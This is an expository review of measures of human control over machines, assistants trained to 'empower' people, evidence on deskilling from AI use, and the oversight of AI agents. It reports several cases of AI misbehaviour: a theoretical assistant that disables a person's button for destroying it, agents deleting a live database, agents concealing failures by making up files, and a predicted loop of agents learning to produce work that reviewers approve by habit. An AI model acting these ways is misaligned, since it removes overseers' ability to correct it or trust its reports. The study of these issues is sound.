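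Sen's wider work on capability adds a second objection to counting options. The same resources let different people do different things. A bicycle, for example, gives mobility only to someone who can ride it. Sen therefore judges people's situations by their capabilities, the things they can actually do or be. According to Foster, in *Freedom, Opportunity & Wellbeing*, Sen also wants to consider how a person came to choose and what the rejected alternatives were like. A panel of sixteen commands is likewise a resource, and what an operator can do with it depends on awareness, skill and effective authority.

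### Influence in bits

In 2005 the computer scientists Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a measure that takes reliability into account. They called it empowerment, and it measures how much an agent's actions can influence what the agent later observes. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, write it as

empowerment = max I(A; O)

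where A is a sequence of actions, O is the observation that follows, and I is the mutual information between them. The maximum is over all the ways of choosing the actions.

Mutual information is the average amount by which seeing an outcome reduces the uncertainty of a colleague who did not see the command about which command the operator gave. It is measured in bits. One bit settles a choice between two equally likely possibilities, two bits a choice among four, and four bits a choice among sixteen. As *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) explains, an agent whose actions do nothing has zero bits of empowerment, and one with perfect control over N distinguishable outcomes has log₂ N bits. Communications engineers call the maximum mutual information the capacity of a channel, meaning the most information a noisy line can carry per use.

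Salge, Glackin and Polani stress in *Empowerment* (2013) that empowerment measures an agent's potential influence, whether or not the agent ever uses it. The measure also depends on what the agent can sense. *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality* (2024) gives the example of a robot that can push a box but can't detect where the box is, so the pushing adds nothing to its empowerment. Similarly, a working valve adds nothing to an operator's empowerment if it affects none of the operator's readings.

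### Four options against sixteen

Empowerment normally starts from an action, such as pressing a button. To include the operator's own slips, one can start instead from the outcome the operator intends. Suppose there are N outcomes, and the operator gets a wrong one with probability *e*, spread evenly over the other N − 1. The capacity is then

C = log₂ N − H(*e*) − *e* × log₂(N − 1)

with

H(*e*) = −*e* log₂ *e* − (1 − *e*) log₂(1 − *e*)

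The first term is the colleague's uncertainty before seeing the outcome, and the other two make up the uncertainty that remains afterwards. H(*e*), the binary entropy, is the uncertainty about whether an error occurred. If one did, which happens in a share *e* of cases, the colleague still has to work out which of the other N − 1 outcomes the operator wanted.

| Options | Error rate | Capacity (bits) |
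|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2% | 1.83 |
| 16 | 2% | 3.78 |
| 16 | 10% | 3.14 |
| 16 | 32% | 1.85 |
| 16 | 50% | 1.05 |

Going from a four-option panel to a sixteen-option panel roughly doubles the capacity if the error rate stays at 2%. If the larger panel's error rate rises to 50%, its capacity is much lower than that of the smaller panel at 2%. The two capacities are equal when the larger panel's error rate is about 32%.

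That threshold is too generous for most operators. Few people would say that a pilot who gets the wrong result one time in three has as much control as one who gets it wrong one time in fifty. The formula gives them equal scores because capacity describes many uses of a channel. An engineer sending data over a noisy line can add redundancy to let the receiver correct errors, and the extra symbols more than make up for the mistakes. But a pilot close to the ground makes one choice and can't average its result with those of the next hundred.

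Exercisable control is a stricter measure that counts only the options an operator can reliably choose in the time available. If "reliably" means 95% of the time, all four options on the small panel count, but none of the sixteen do, because their error rate is 32%.

The operator can also lose options to the machine. Suppose the operator never errs, but 60% of the time the machine ignores the command and produces an outcome of its own, which anyone can recognise as the machine's. The colleague learns the full four bits in 40% of cases and nothing in the rest, so the capacity is

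(1 − 0.6) × 4 = 1.6 bits

Four commands that always work give the operator 2 bits of control. The larger system gives more only if it overrules the operator less than half the time. This calculation measures only the operator's control, so it counts every override as a loss, even one that prevents a stall. To decide whether the overrides are worthwhile, a designer has to compare their harms and benefits separately.

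Time removes options as well. An outcome is available in an emergency only if

time to detect + time to diagnose + time to act ≤ time available

Suppose operators have 60 seconds to respond to a problem. On a simple system, they notice it in 15 seconds and diagnose it in 20. The slowest of the four actions takes 20 seconds, so all four are available. A larger system has more readings to check, so diagnosis takes 40 seconds and leaves 5 to act. If only three of the sixteen actions are that quick, the operator has three options, or 1.58 bits at most. If operators had two minutes and no action took longer than one, they could use all sixteen. The same expansion can therefore give operators more control in normal running and less in an emergency, when they are most likely to need it.

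### Influence without control

Empowerment can be high even when the operator rarely gets the intended outcome. A machine might have sixteen commands and a hidden mode that is equally likely to be on or off. With the mode off, each command produces the intended outcome. With the mode on, it produces a different outcome that no other command can cause. Each of the 32 possible outcomes can come from only one command, so anyone who sees the outcome can tell which command the operator gave. Empowerment is therefore the full 4 bits, yet the operator gets the intended outcome only half the time. The crew of Air Inter 148 seem to have faced this problem, since the same digits could order a gentle or a steep descent depending on the mode.

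If the designers showed the mode and let the operator switch it, the operator could produce any of the 32 outcomes at will. Capacity would rise only from 4 bits to 5, but the operator would go from getting the intended outcome half the time to getting it every time.

Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig prove in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) that this gap between influence and control is general. In one of their examples, a person has two possible goals and an interface that achieves the chosen one 90% of the time. An observer who sees the results learns 0.9 bits about which goal the person was pursuing. If someone swaps the two controls, the observer still learns 0.9 bits, but the person never gets the intended result. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues credit Reddy, Levine and Dragan with noticing in 2022 that shuffling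 the keys of an interface doesn't change how much information passes through it.

A person who used the swapped controls long enough would learn the new arrangement and regain control. The result is therefore most worrying when the arrangement keeps changing, as with a hidden mode, or when the operator has only one attempt.

An assistant that maximises empowerment can also prefer a useless interface. In another of their examples, a person has three steps and four goals, and an assistant can unlock either the goals or a board of seven switches that affect nothing the person cares about. With the board, the person has eight choices at each step (flip one of the switches or do nothing), which gives 8³ = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits. With the goals, the person can reach any one of the four at step one, two or three, or reach none, which gives only 13 histories, or 3.7 bits. The switches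 therefore get the higher empowerment score, and adding more of them widens the gap.

One remedy is to decide in advance which outcomes matter. Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Empowered Agents*, train agents to increase their own empowerment, and warn that an agent can score highly by disturbing things that are controllable but meaningless. In a survival game, they therefore count only the agent's influence over its inventory. This works in a game because the designers know what is useful, but in a plant someone would have to list the outcomes worth controlling. Making that list would reintroduce preferences, as Sen wanted.

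Control guarantees influence, but the reverse isn't true. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show that if a person tries to reach one of N equally likely, mutually exclusive goals and fails at an average rate *e*, the results must reveal at least log₂ N − H(*e*) − *e* × log₂(N − 1) bits about the goal. The same expression gives the capacity of the noisy panel. They suggest that a company could use interaction logs to monitor its users' power, by recording how often users achieve their goals and how often they would have achieved them by chance. The success rate is probably the more useful figure by itself, because it falls to zero when someone swaps the controls.

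Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, build their measure of a person's power on goals from the start:

power = log₂ Σ C(*g*)^ζ

Here C(*g*) is the chance that the person would achieve goal *g* if they pursued it, discounted for delay, and the sum runs over all possible goals. The exponent ζ (zeta) sets how strongly the measure favours reliable goals over unreliable ones, and its suggested value is 2. The table applies the measure to the systems above, leaving out the discount and treating each intended outcome as a goal.

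| System | Empowerment (bits) | Operator gets the intended outcome | Power with ζ = 2 (bits) | Outcomes available at 95% reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four commands, 2% errors | 1.83 | 98% | 1.94 | 4 |
| Sixteen commands, 50% errors | 1.05 | 50% | 2.00 | 0 |
| Sixteen commands, machine overrules 60% | 1.60 | 40% | 1.36 | 0 |
| Sixteen commands, hidden mode | 4.00 | 50% | 2.00 | 0 |

The power measure halves the score of the hidden mode, which is an improvement on empowerment. But it ranks sixteen commands that fail half the time slightly above four that almost always work. The order reverses once ζ exceeds about 2.06. Choosing the exponent ζ therefore means judging how much weight to give reliability, and 2 seems low for any job in which the wrong outcome can kill someone. None of the four columns measures how bad the wrong outcomes are.

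### Assistants trained to empower people

Since 2024 several groups have used these measures as objectives for AI assistants. The measures are attractive because an assistant can clear obstacles to many different goals without needing to guess what a person wants.

In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) trained assistants to maximise effective empowerment, the mutual information between what a person does now and what happens later. This measure is based on how the person really behaves, whereas the original measure assumes the best possible behaviour. An assistant therefore gets no credit for options the person never uses. They tested the method with simulated people in a grid with movable blocks and in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. In a cramped kitchen, the simulated cook and the assistant scored 91 on average, compared with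 69 when the assistant acted at random and 5 with an earlier empowerment method.

Myers and colleagues also proved that, over a long enough horizon, raising effective empowerment raises a guaranteed minimum for the person's average reward. The proof assumes that every state is reachable and that the person's possible goals are spread evenly over all states. Real goals are not, as the board of useless switches illustrates. They also warn that keeping options open can conflict with what someone wants. For example, a couple who have a child can take fewer kinds of holiday, but an assistant should not discourage them from becoming parents.

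Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to programming. Their method, Empower, cuts an existing program at a random point and uses a language model to estimate how predictable the next stretch of code is. It trains the assistant to write the longest stretch whose estimated probability stays above a threshold, and then to stop. They reason that predictable code carries little of the programmer's influence over the result, so the assistant can write it and leave the real decisions to the programmer. The method represents the programmer only by the language model's estimate of what he or she would type next. Another language model, not people, wrote the training programs.

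When a language model simulated the programmer, Empower raised the share of problems solved by an average of 192% over assistants trained by ordinary imitation. Ellis and colleagues then compared Empower, in a double-blind study with 18 people, with an untrained model whose suggestions they capped at 20 tokens (short pieces of text).

| | Empower | Untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would rather use it | 78% | 22% |
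| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

People clearly preferred Empower, but the study can't show that empowerment was the reason. Its suggestions were about half as long and much less frequent, so people may just have liked being interrupted less. From the figures, participants also appear to have accepted fewer of its suggestions in total, about 17 each compared with 21. The simulation offers some evidence against this explanation, because an untrained model with a tighter cap of 10 tokens had a similar acceptance rate in some tests but solved fewer problems.

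The threshold also differed between the two experiments. In the simulation, the assistant learned to write only code with an estimated probability of at least 80%. In the version that people used, the threshold was about 6%. This is less permissive than it sounds, since a ten-token suggestion meets it with an average probability of 76% per token, but it still lets the assistant do much more than complete obvious code.

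An assistant that gives one person more influence can leave another with less. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) put a simulated user, a bystander and an assistant in small grids with walls and boxes. Depending on what the assistant could do, training it to empower the user reduced the bystander's empowerment in 27% to 56% of layouts, compared with an assistant that acted at random. In some layouts the assistant stood on the square the bystander was trying to reach. In others it left the bystander shut in a corner because letting the bystander out did not help the user. When the researchers trained the assistant to raise the sum of both people's empowerment, the bystander did better in about half of the affected layouts and no worse in the rest, but the user achieved significantly less.

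Heitzig and Potham have the most detailed model of the person. It can include the mistakes people make, what they expect others to do and the social norms they follow. So far they have analysed the consequences only in theory and in toy examples. In one, an assistant decides how many options to offer someone who sometimes picks the wrong one. The best number is

*k* ≈ (*e*^β − 1) / (ζ − 1)

where *e* is now the mathematical constant 2.718 and β measures how accurately the person chooses. An assistant that maximised ordinary empowerment would offer as many options as possible.

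The idea is sensible, but the result depends heavily on ζ. A person with β = 3 picks the right one of two options 95% of the time. With ζ = 2, the assistant would offer this person 19 options, and they would pick the right one only 53% of the time. With ζ = 10, it would offer two options. For people who choose accurately, the success rate at the best menu size is close to 1 − 1/ζ, so a designer who wants 90% reliability needs a ζ of about 10.

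In another example, the assistant can ask for confirmation before it acts. If the person makes a mistake 10% of the time and each step of delay lowers the value of success by 1%, the best policy is to ask once. That raises the person's discounted chance of getting what they want from about 0.89 to 0.96. In a third example, the assistant would usually let a person pause it, but for most settings it would disable a button that destroyed it, because the person would permanently lose its help. An objective meant to protect human power would thus remove one of the person's overrides. Heitzig and Potham aren't sure that this is undesirable, but an operator who had concluded that the assistant was faulty would have good reason to think it is.

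None of these objectives tracks whether the person is becoming more or less skilled. Myers and colleagues' measure would detect a change in skill that altered the person's behaviour, but they did not test whether their assistants improved or eroded skills. Ellis and colleagues gave participants 25 minutes to work without an assistant before trying the two versions, but did not test afterwards whether they understood the finished code or could have written it alone. In Heitzig and Potham's examples, a person's error rate is fixed, so it doesn't rise when skills go unused. They expect their assistant to teach useful skills, but call this an intuition. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a set of tests for AI assistants, does score them on whether they encourage learning. In a typical test, a simulated student asks for guidance but not the answer, and the assistant scores well if its reply helps without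 giving the answer away, but the test doesn't measure what a student learns from the reply.

To discourage dependence, Heitzig and Potham suggest making the assistant plan as if it had a small chance of turning random or harmful. Whether that would preserve a person's skill depends on how large the chance is. Suppose a person succeeds 99% of the time with the assistant. Without it, the person would succeed 90% of the time if in practice and 30% if not. If the assistant is unavailable on 1% of occasions, the overall success rates are

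0.99 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.90 = 98.9% in practice

0.99 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.30 = 98.3% out of practice

Losing most of the person's skill lowers the overall success rate by only 0.6 percentage points. If regular practice lowered the success rate with the assistant from 99% to 98%, the overall rate for a practised person would be 97.9%, which is below the rate for someone whose skill had faded. An assistant that maximised the overall rate would therefore let the skill fade. It would protect the skill only if its calculation assumed that it would be unavailable more than about 1.6% of the time, or allowed for a permanent failure, after which the person would need the skill every time.

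## Do people who work with AI lose skills they need without it?

In that calculation, the fading of the person's skill is an assumption. Researchers have begun to test whether this happens to people who use AI at work or school, but "deskilling" covers several outcomes. People may get better results while the AI is available and return to their old standard without it. They may do worse without it than they used to, which shows a loss of skill only if they are trying as hard as before on equally difficult cases. Or they may never learn the job, because the AI did the part they would have learned from. The best experiments show people failing to learn. The evidence that experienced professionals lose skills is weaker, and the studies disagree.

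### Students who practised with AI

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial at a large high school in Turkey. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes took part in four 90-minute maths sessions in autumn 2023. Some practised with GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT. Others used GPT Tutor, the same model with instructions designed to protect learning, and a control group practised without AI.

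*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an early version of the paper by Bastani and colleagues, reports that students did 48% better than the control group during practice with GPT Base and 127% better with GPT Tutor. When they later worked without AI, those who had used GPT Base did 17% worse than the control group. This harm was essentially absent among students who had used GPT Tutor.

The students with GPT Base learned less from practising the material rather than losing a skill they already had, since they were still being taught it. Students with GPT Tutor did more than twice as well as the control group in practice but only about as well without the tool, so practice results can reveal little about learning. GPT Tutor's safeguard prevented harm but produced no clear lasting gain. Students who used AI also overestimated how much they had learned, according to Knowledge at Wharton, a business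 school's magazine. The drivers in the Macquarie simulator study similarly overrated their awareness.

### Learning a programming library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, found a similar effect in adults, more than half of whom had been programming for at least seven years. They gave 52 people two tasks using Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) that none of them had used before. Half had a chat assistant that could write correct solutions to both tasks. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for the tasks, then took a quiz without AI on finding bugs, reading code and understanding the concepts.

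The people with AI scored on average 4.15 points out of 27 lower. Shen and Tamkin call this a 17% difference, although 4.15 points is about 15% of the total. The AI group was not significantly faster (p = 0.39), partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes composing questions. But everyone with AI finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people without it ran out of time.

The gap was widest on the debugging questions. The people without AI had made more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, which is probably how they learned to recognise errors.

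Shen and Tamkin then watched screen recordings and sorted most of the AI users into six groups:

| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
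| Began with a question or two, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find or check for bugs again and again | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

These figures imply that the AI users averaged about 51%, and so the people without AI averaged about 66%. The twelve people in the top three groups averaged 69%, which suggests that asking for explanations can prevent any loss of learning.

However, the groups are tiny, and people chose for themselves how to use the AI. Someone who asks about concepts may already be a more able or more curious programmer. *Unpacking Vibe Coding* (2026) found that the strongest and weakest programming students interact with AI differently. In *AI-Assisted Help-Seeking Trajectories in Programming Education from an SRL-Informed Perspective* (2026), how students used AI was more clearly related to how many times they submitted code than to their scores. The Turkish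 trial is better evidence that a safeguard works, because the researchers decided who got GPT Tutor.

Shen and Tamkin told participants to finish as fast as they could, which may have encouraged them to hand work to the AI. The quiz came straight afterwards, so it can't show whether the AI users would have caught up after another week of using the library. Shen and Tamkin expect more harm from AI agents, which can write code without the user having to think of a question, but they did not test any.

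### Fewer adenomas in Poland

The main evidence that professionals lose a skill they already have comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor called an endoscopist uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A standard measure of quality is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. AI software can help by marking suspicious spots on the screen.

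Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced this software in late 2021. It switched on or off automatically depending on the date, so the same 19 endoscopists continued to do some examinations without it. They found adenomas in 28.4% of patients (226 of 795) in the three months before the software arrived. In the three months afterwards, the rate in examinations without AI was 22.4% (145 of 648), a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

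These doctors probably didn't lose much skill in so short a time. They had almost 28 years of experience on average, and after the change they still did 47% of the examinations in the study without AI. Budzyń and colleagues argue that the skills of such experienced doctors would probably not change much in a few months. They use this to rule out a drift unrelated to AI, but it is equally an argument against a rapid loss caused by AI. They suggest that people who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it. If so, the doctors were making less effort, which they could presumably reverse faster than a loss of skill.

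The patients changed too. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The median age fell from 62 to 59, and adenomas are more common in older people. The age shift explains only a little of the decline. The doctors found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and 14.8% of younger ones, so the share of older patients would have had to fall by about 29 percentage points (6.0 / 20.8) to explain all of it. Adjusting for age and sex barely changed the result. But the centres recorded no reason for more than a third of the examinations, so the patients may have differed in other ways.

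The results of the examinations with AI are also hard to explain by a loss of unaided skill alone. With AI, the doctors in Poland found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, compared with 28.4% before they had any AI, although the difference was not statistically significant. In a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials, AI raised detection by about 8 percentage points. If only the doctors' unaided skill had declined, their detection rate with AI should have been well above 28.4%.

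Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the earlier trials exaggerated the benefit of AI, because doctors in those trials may have done worse than usual when the AI was off. Differences between patients, or doctors making less effort both with and without AI, could also explain the Polish figures.

Much of the fall came from the five women among the 19 endoscopists, whose rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%. The men's rate fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change that chance could explain. The women's rate had been unusually high, so part of their fall may have been a return to normal. In a reply to letters about the study, its authors fairly described their work as "hypothesis-generating".

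### Two colonoscopy studies that found no decline

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, 2026). They measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp (a growth on the bowel lining) at least 5 mm across.

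| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors did better with AI. They also seemed to keep some of the improvement afterwards, but this apparent effect disappeared when the researchers accounted for which doctor had done each examination. The experienced doctors' results did not change significantly at any point.

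This is good news, but the study could have missed a moderate loss. The confidence interval for the experienced doctors allows for anything between a fall to about 23% and a rise to about 31%. These doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may have paid it little attention and never come to depend on it. Three of the inexperienced doctors did at most 25 examinations in the last phase.

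Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. They suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary, disappearing once the AI is gone. A Japanese study counts against this explanation. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, installed AI in half of one hospital's endoscopy rooms and analysed 4,712 patients over three years. Detection in the rooms without AI did not decline while AI was in use in the others, but three years of extra experience could have hidden a loss.

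A 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?*, identified the Polish study as the only direct evidence of deskilling in clinicians. Two other studies found no decline, so the Polish study is too weak to establish that AI makes doctors lose skill.

### Recruiters who feel in control

People can keep their judgement and still lose influence over a decision. In *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 recruiters in the United States between September and December 2025. Most felt they alone made their hiring decisions, but many used AI to write the job requirements, interview questions and rubrics for scoring candidates, and to summarise the interviews.

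An AI agent approved 15% of applicants, and one recruiter moved them to the next stage "almost blindly". She still felt in control, because she was responsible and the agent did what she told it. She had formal authority over every application, but in practice she chose only among the people the agent had approved. A recruitment director described a team that ranked candidates with an AI-written rubric and didn't notice that the rubric included an item it shouldn't have.

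Surati and colleagues also report deskilling, especially among junior recruiters, but their examples have other explanations. One participant no longer wanted to read résumés because it was like reading a book, but may have been making less effort rather than losing the skill. A recruiter with a year's experience was trying to depend less on ChatGPT in case she lost access to it, but she may never have learned to do the job without it. The work had also changed, because applicants were using AI to apply for more jobs and to match their résumés to the advertisements.

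A few recruiters had gained skills. One learned from ChatGPT how to write an Excel lookup formula herself, and another used it to understand the technical jobs she was filling. The researchers did not test anyone's performance, and they interviewed only AI users, most of whom they found by contacting 560 people on LinkedIn. The interviews are good evidence that people can overlook AI's influence on their decisions, but we can't tell from them how common this is or whether the recruiters now choose worse candidates.

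### Is every lost skill still needed?

AI also lets people do work they could not do before. Shen and Tamkin cite a study of consultants without technical training who could do data science tasks with AI but not without it. Its authors compared the AI to an exoskeleton. The consultants had not lost any skills. The inexperienced Norwegian doctors also found more polyps with AI, which benefits their patients even if the doctors learn nothing from it.

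Some skills may no longer be worth keeping. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter about the Polish study, compare AI to calculators and autopilots and argue that doctors may be reallocating their skills. Doctors who focus less on scanning each image can focus more on exposing the whole bowel lining and judging what is there. The letter's writers think this becomes unsafe only if hospitals don't preserve the abilities doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong.

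The comparison with calculators works only where AI is similarly dependable. According to the review *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* (2026), detection software helps less, or less consistently, with sessile serrated lesions, another kind of growth that can become cancerous. Doctors therefore still need to look for these themselves.

AI may also change how much expertise employers require. Xu, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy*, model a firm whose workers handle routine problems and pass the harder ones to experts. The AI sometimes gives wrong answers that look right, and only people who know the subject can spot them. The model's prediction depends on who uses the AI and how:

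- If the AI does the workers' tasks and they check the results, the firm should hire fewer but more knowledgeable workers. They catch more errors and take up less of the experts' time.
- If the AI helps workers solve problems themselves, the firm can hire people who know less.
- If the AI does some of the experts' work or speeds it up, the firm can again hire less knowledgeable workers, because getting expert help becomes cheaper.

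Xu and colleagues cite a finding that firms adopting generative AI cut junior employment by 9 to 10% within six quarters, while senior employment barely changed. This fits the case in which AI does the workers' tasks, though a fall in hiring doesn't show that the remaining jobs need more skill.

The model also predicts what expertise firms will want, but people may not acquire it. If AI does the entry-level work, junior staff may not encounter the kinds of errors that taught Shen and Tamkin's control group to debug. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) summarises a model by Caosun and Aral in which even people who foresee the long-term loss of skill may rationally choose to rely on AI. Firms could therefore need more expertise while their staff develop less.

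### How similar is this to what happened to pilots?

In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and his co-authors compare their result with Haslbeck and Hoermann's finding that long-haul pilots fly less accurately by hand. The comparison is loose, because the long-haul pilots made few landings, while the Polish doctors still did nearly half their examinations without AI.

The two kinds of study also measure different things. Haslbeck and Hoermann's pilots all flew the same approach in a simulator and knew they were being tested, so the results show roughly what they could do when they tried. The colonoscopy results show what doctors did on ordinary working days, with patients who differed from one period to the next. The pilot studies are therefore better evidence of weaker skill. However, *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) concludes that neither the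 medical nor the aviation evidence isolates the mechanism.

The experiments on students and programmers establish cause more clearly than any of the studies of pilots, because the researchers decided who got AI. But they measured learning, and only over minutes or a few lessons. They therefore support Casner and his colleagues' warning about future pilots who get less training in hand-flying more than they support the team's results for 16 pilots who had learned to fly by hand long before.

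The skills affected were somewhat similar. The programmers with AI fell furthest behind in finding bugs, and Casner's pilots had more trouble with navigation and failed instruments than with ordinary hand-flying. But the pilots had once learned to navigate by radio beacon and then stopped practising, while the programmers had never learned to debug Trio code.

Researchers could test whether doctors lose skill by showing them the same recorded colonoscopies before they start using AI and again a year or two later. Paying the doctors for each adenoma they found, with a penalty for false alarms, would help show whether they could still find adenomas when they had a reason to try. The study would also need a comparison group of doctors who don't use AI, who may soon be hard to recruit.

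## Can a person supervise AI agents that act faster than anyone can follow?

The programmers in Shen and Tamkin's experiment had to ask their assistant for each piece of help. An AI agent needs less prompting because it takes a goal, makes a plan and carries it out by running commands, editing files and using other software. The person who set the goal then supervises the agent, which may finish several more steps while that person is still reading about the first.

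Suppose a developer at an online shop asks a coding agent to add a feature that lets customers change their email address. The developer sets the goal and decides which files and databases the agent may use. The agent proposes a plan, which the developer approves or changes. While working, the agent may ask permission to run certain commands, and the developer can watch and redirect it. At the end, the developer checks the new code, usually by reading it and running tests.

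The shop's database links each order to the customer's email address, so if the agent's code changes only the address, customers will lose their order history. The code would still pass a test that checked only whether the address had changed.

The developer is doing supervisory control, but the job differs from a control room operator's or a pilot's. The pilots of Air Inter 148 had only two descent modes to distinguish, whereas an agent has no fixed set of modes and may produce a different plan the next time it gets the same request. A trip in a chemical plant compares a measurement with a limit, but no single measurement shows whether new code is right, because there are many acceptable ways to write it. Nuclear operators train on simulators and need a licence, whereas a developer can start supervising an agent the day they install it.

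The developer also has some advantages. They can usually work on a copy of the code, undo changes and pause the agent without danger, so a coding task often has a safe state. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined almost a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. An AI model judged only 0.8% of the actions to be irreversible, although it could not see what happened afterwards. Deleting data from the shop's live database might be one such action.

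### How developers supervise agents

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025. They did much of their supervising before the agent started. They wrote standing instructions, listed things the agent must never delete, worked out a plan with it and split large jobs into small ones. They rarely watched it work. One developer found that correcting an agent after it went off course didn't help, and had to stop it, rewrite the request and start again.

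The developers talked most about checking finished code, and the researchers identified four shortcuts:

- They treated the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it had done.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the code and the agent's summaries for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know.

With any of these, the shop's lost orders could go unnoticed. The plan might list only the address update, and a developer new to the database wouldn't know that anything was missing.

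Some developers were more careful, including one who read and approved every line because colleagues relied on that developer to know exactly how the code worked. Others let agents run freely on prototypes, which is reasonable if nobody will depend on the result. Dhanorkar and colleagues see the shortcuts as necessary adaptations to a job nobody could do exhaustively.

Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers gave their agents fairly small tasks, which may be why they saw little need to watch them. The interviews show how developers say they supervise, but don't measure how many errors they miss.

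### The right answer from the wrong method

*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, July 2026) shows how an error can survive a check of the results. The study took place in a computational biology laboratory whose scientists were testing how well agents do ordinary research tasks. In one test, an agent had data on how fruit flies moved while a small light turned on and off. It was supposed to calculate each fly's average speed with the light on and with it off, then average across the group.

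The agent's figures fell within the accepted range. The scientists found that it had used one fly to represent the whole group only when they went through its steps. By chance, that fly's speeds were close to the average. Because this was a test, the scientists had an expected answer to compare with the agent's. In new research, they would have had to rely on the method to judge the result.

The project's lead researcher, whom Passi and Singh call Ryo, described another error that is hard to spot. The programming language Python numbers items from zero, while MATLAB starts at one. An agent that moves data between them without allowing for this can shift every label by one video frame. The code still runs and the graph looks plausible, but each label describes the wrong moment in the fly's movement.

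More detailed instructions might prevent such mistakes, since an agent given a short request has to fill in the method and may guess wrong. But writing them requires the scientist to do much of the thinking they hoped to delegate, and the team debated how much detail to give. In one small trial, the agent did slightly better with the long request than with the short one but cost more to run.

Reading everything an agent does is rarely practical either. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents answered a question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The answer was two words long, but the agents exchanged 90 messages totalling 7,230 words, which would take a person half an hour to read at 240 words a minute.

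### Does overseeing agents wear people down?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the problem gets worse with time. In their words, "oversight degrades the overseer". Their argument has four main steps, and the evidence for the later ones is weaker.

| Step in the argument | Main evidence | Does the evidence come from agents? |
|---|---|---|
| Agents can do costly or irreversible things before anyone checks the results | Incidents, such as an agent deleting a company's live database | Yes |
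| People can't keep up with the information and requests, so they skim and approve by habit | Interviews with developers, personal accounts and older research on automation | Partly |
| With long use, people lose skill and think less critically | Studies of colonoscopy, essay writing and users of generative AI | No |
| Developers train agents on people's careless approvals, so agents learn to produce work that is easy to approve | Studies of chatbots that flatter their users | Mostly not |

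The first two steps are convincing. The third relies on analogy, and the colonoscopy study is too weak to establish a loss of skill even among doctors. Mitchell and colleagues cite no study that followed people who supervised agents and then tested them without the agents. Most of their evidence concerns people who stopped doing a task themselves, which isn't the same as overseeing it. A developer who reads every line an agent writes might learn from it, as some of Shen and Tamkin's programmers did by asking for explanations.

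The fourth step is a prediction, which Mitchell and colleagues call a "potential" feedback loop. They cite a study in which agents concealed failures, for example by making up files, but the study doesn't show that the agents learned to do this from tired reviewers. The loop is plausible because companies use people's reactions to train models. Someone could test it by checking whether agents trained on hurried approvals write more confident and less informative summaries than agents trained on careful approvals.

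The interviews, the laboratory study and this argument share an author, Samir Passi, so their agreement is also weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the person is expected to authorise. This difference makes supervision harder, but it doesn't show that people can't learn to do it. Records of how people use agents give some evidence on both sides.

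### What a 97% approval rate means

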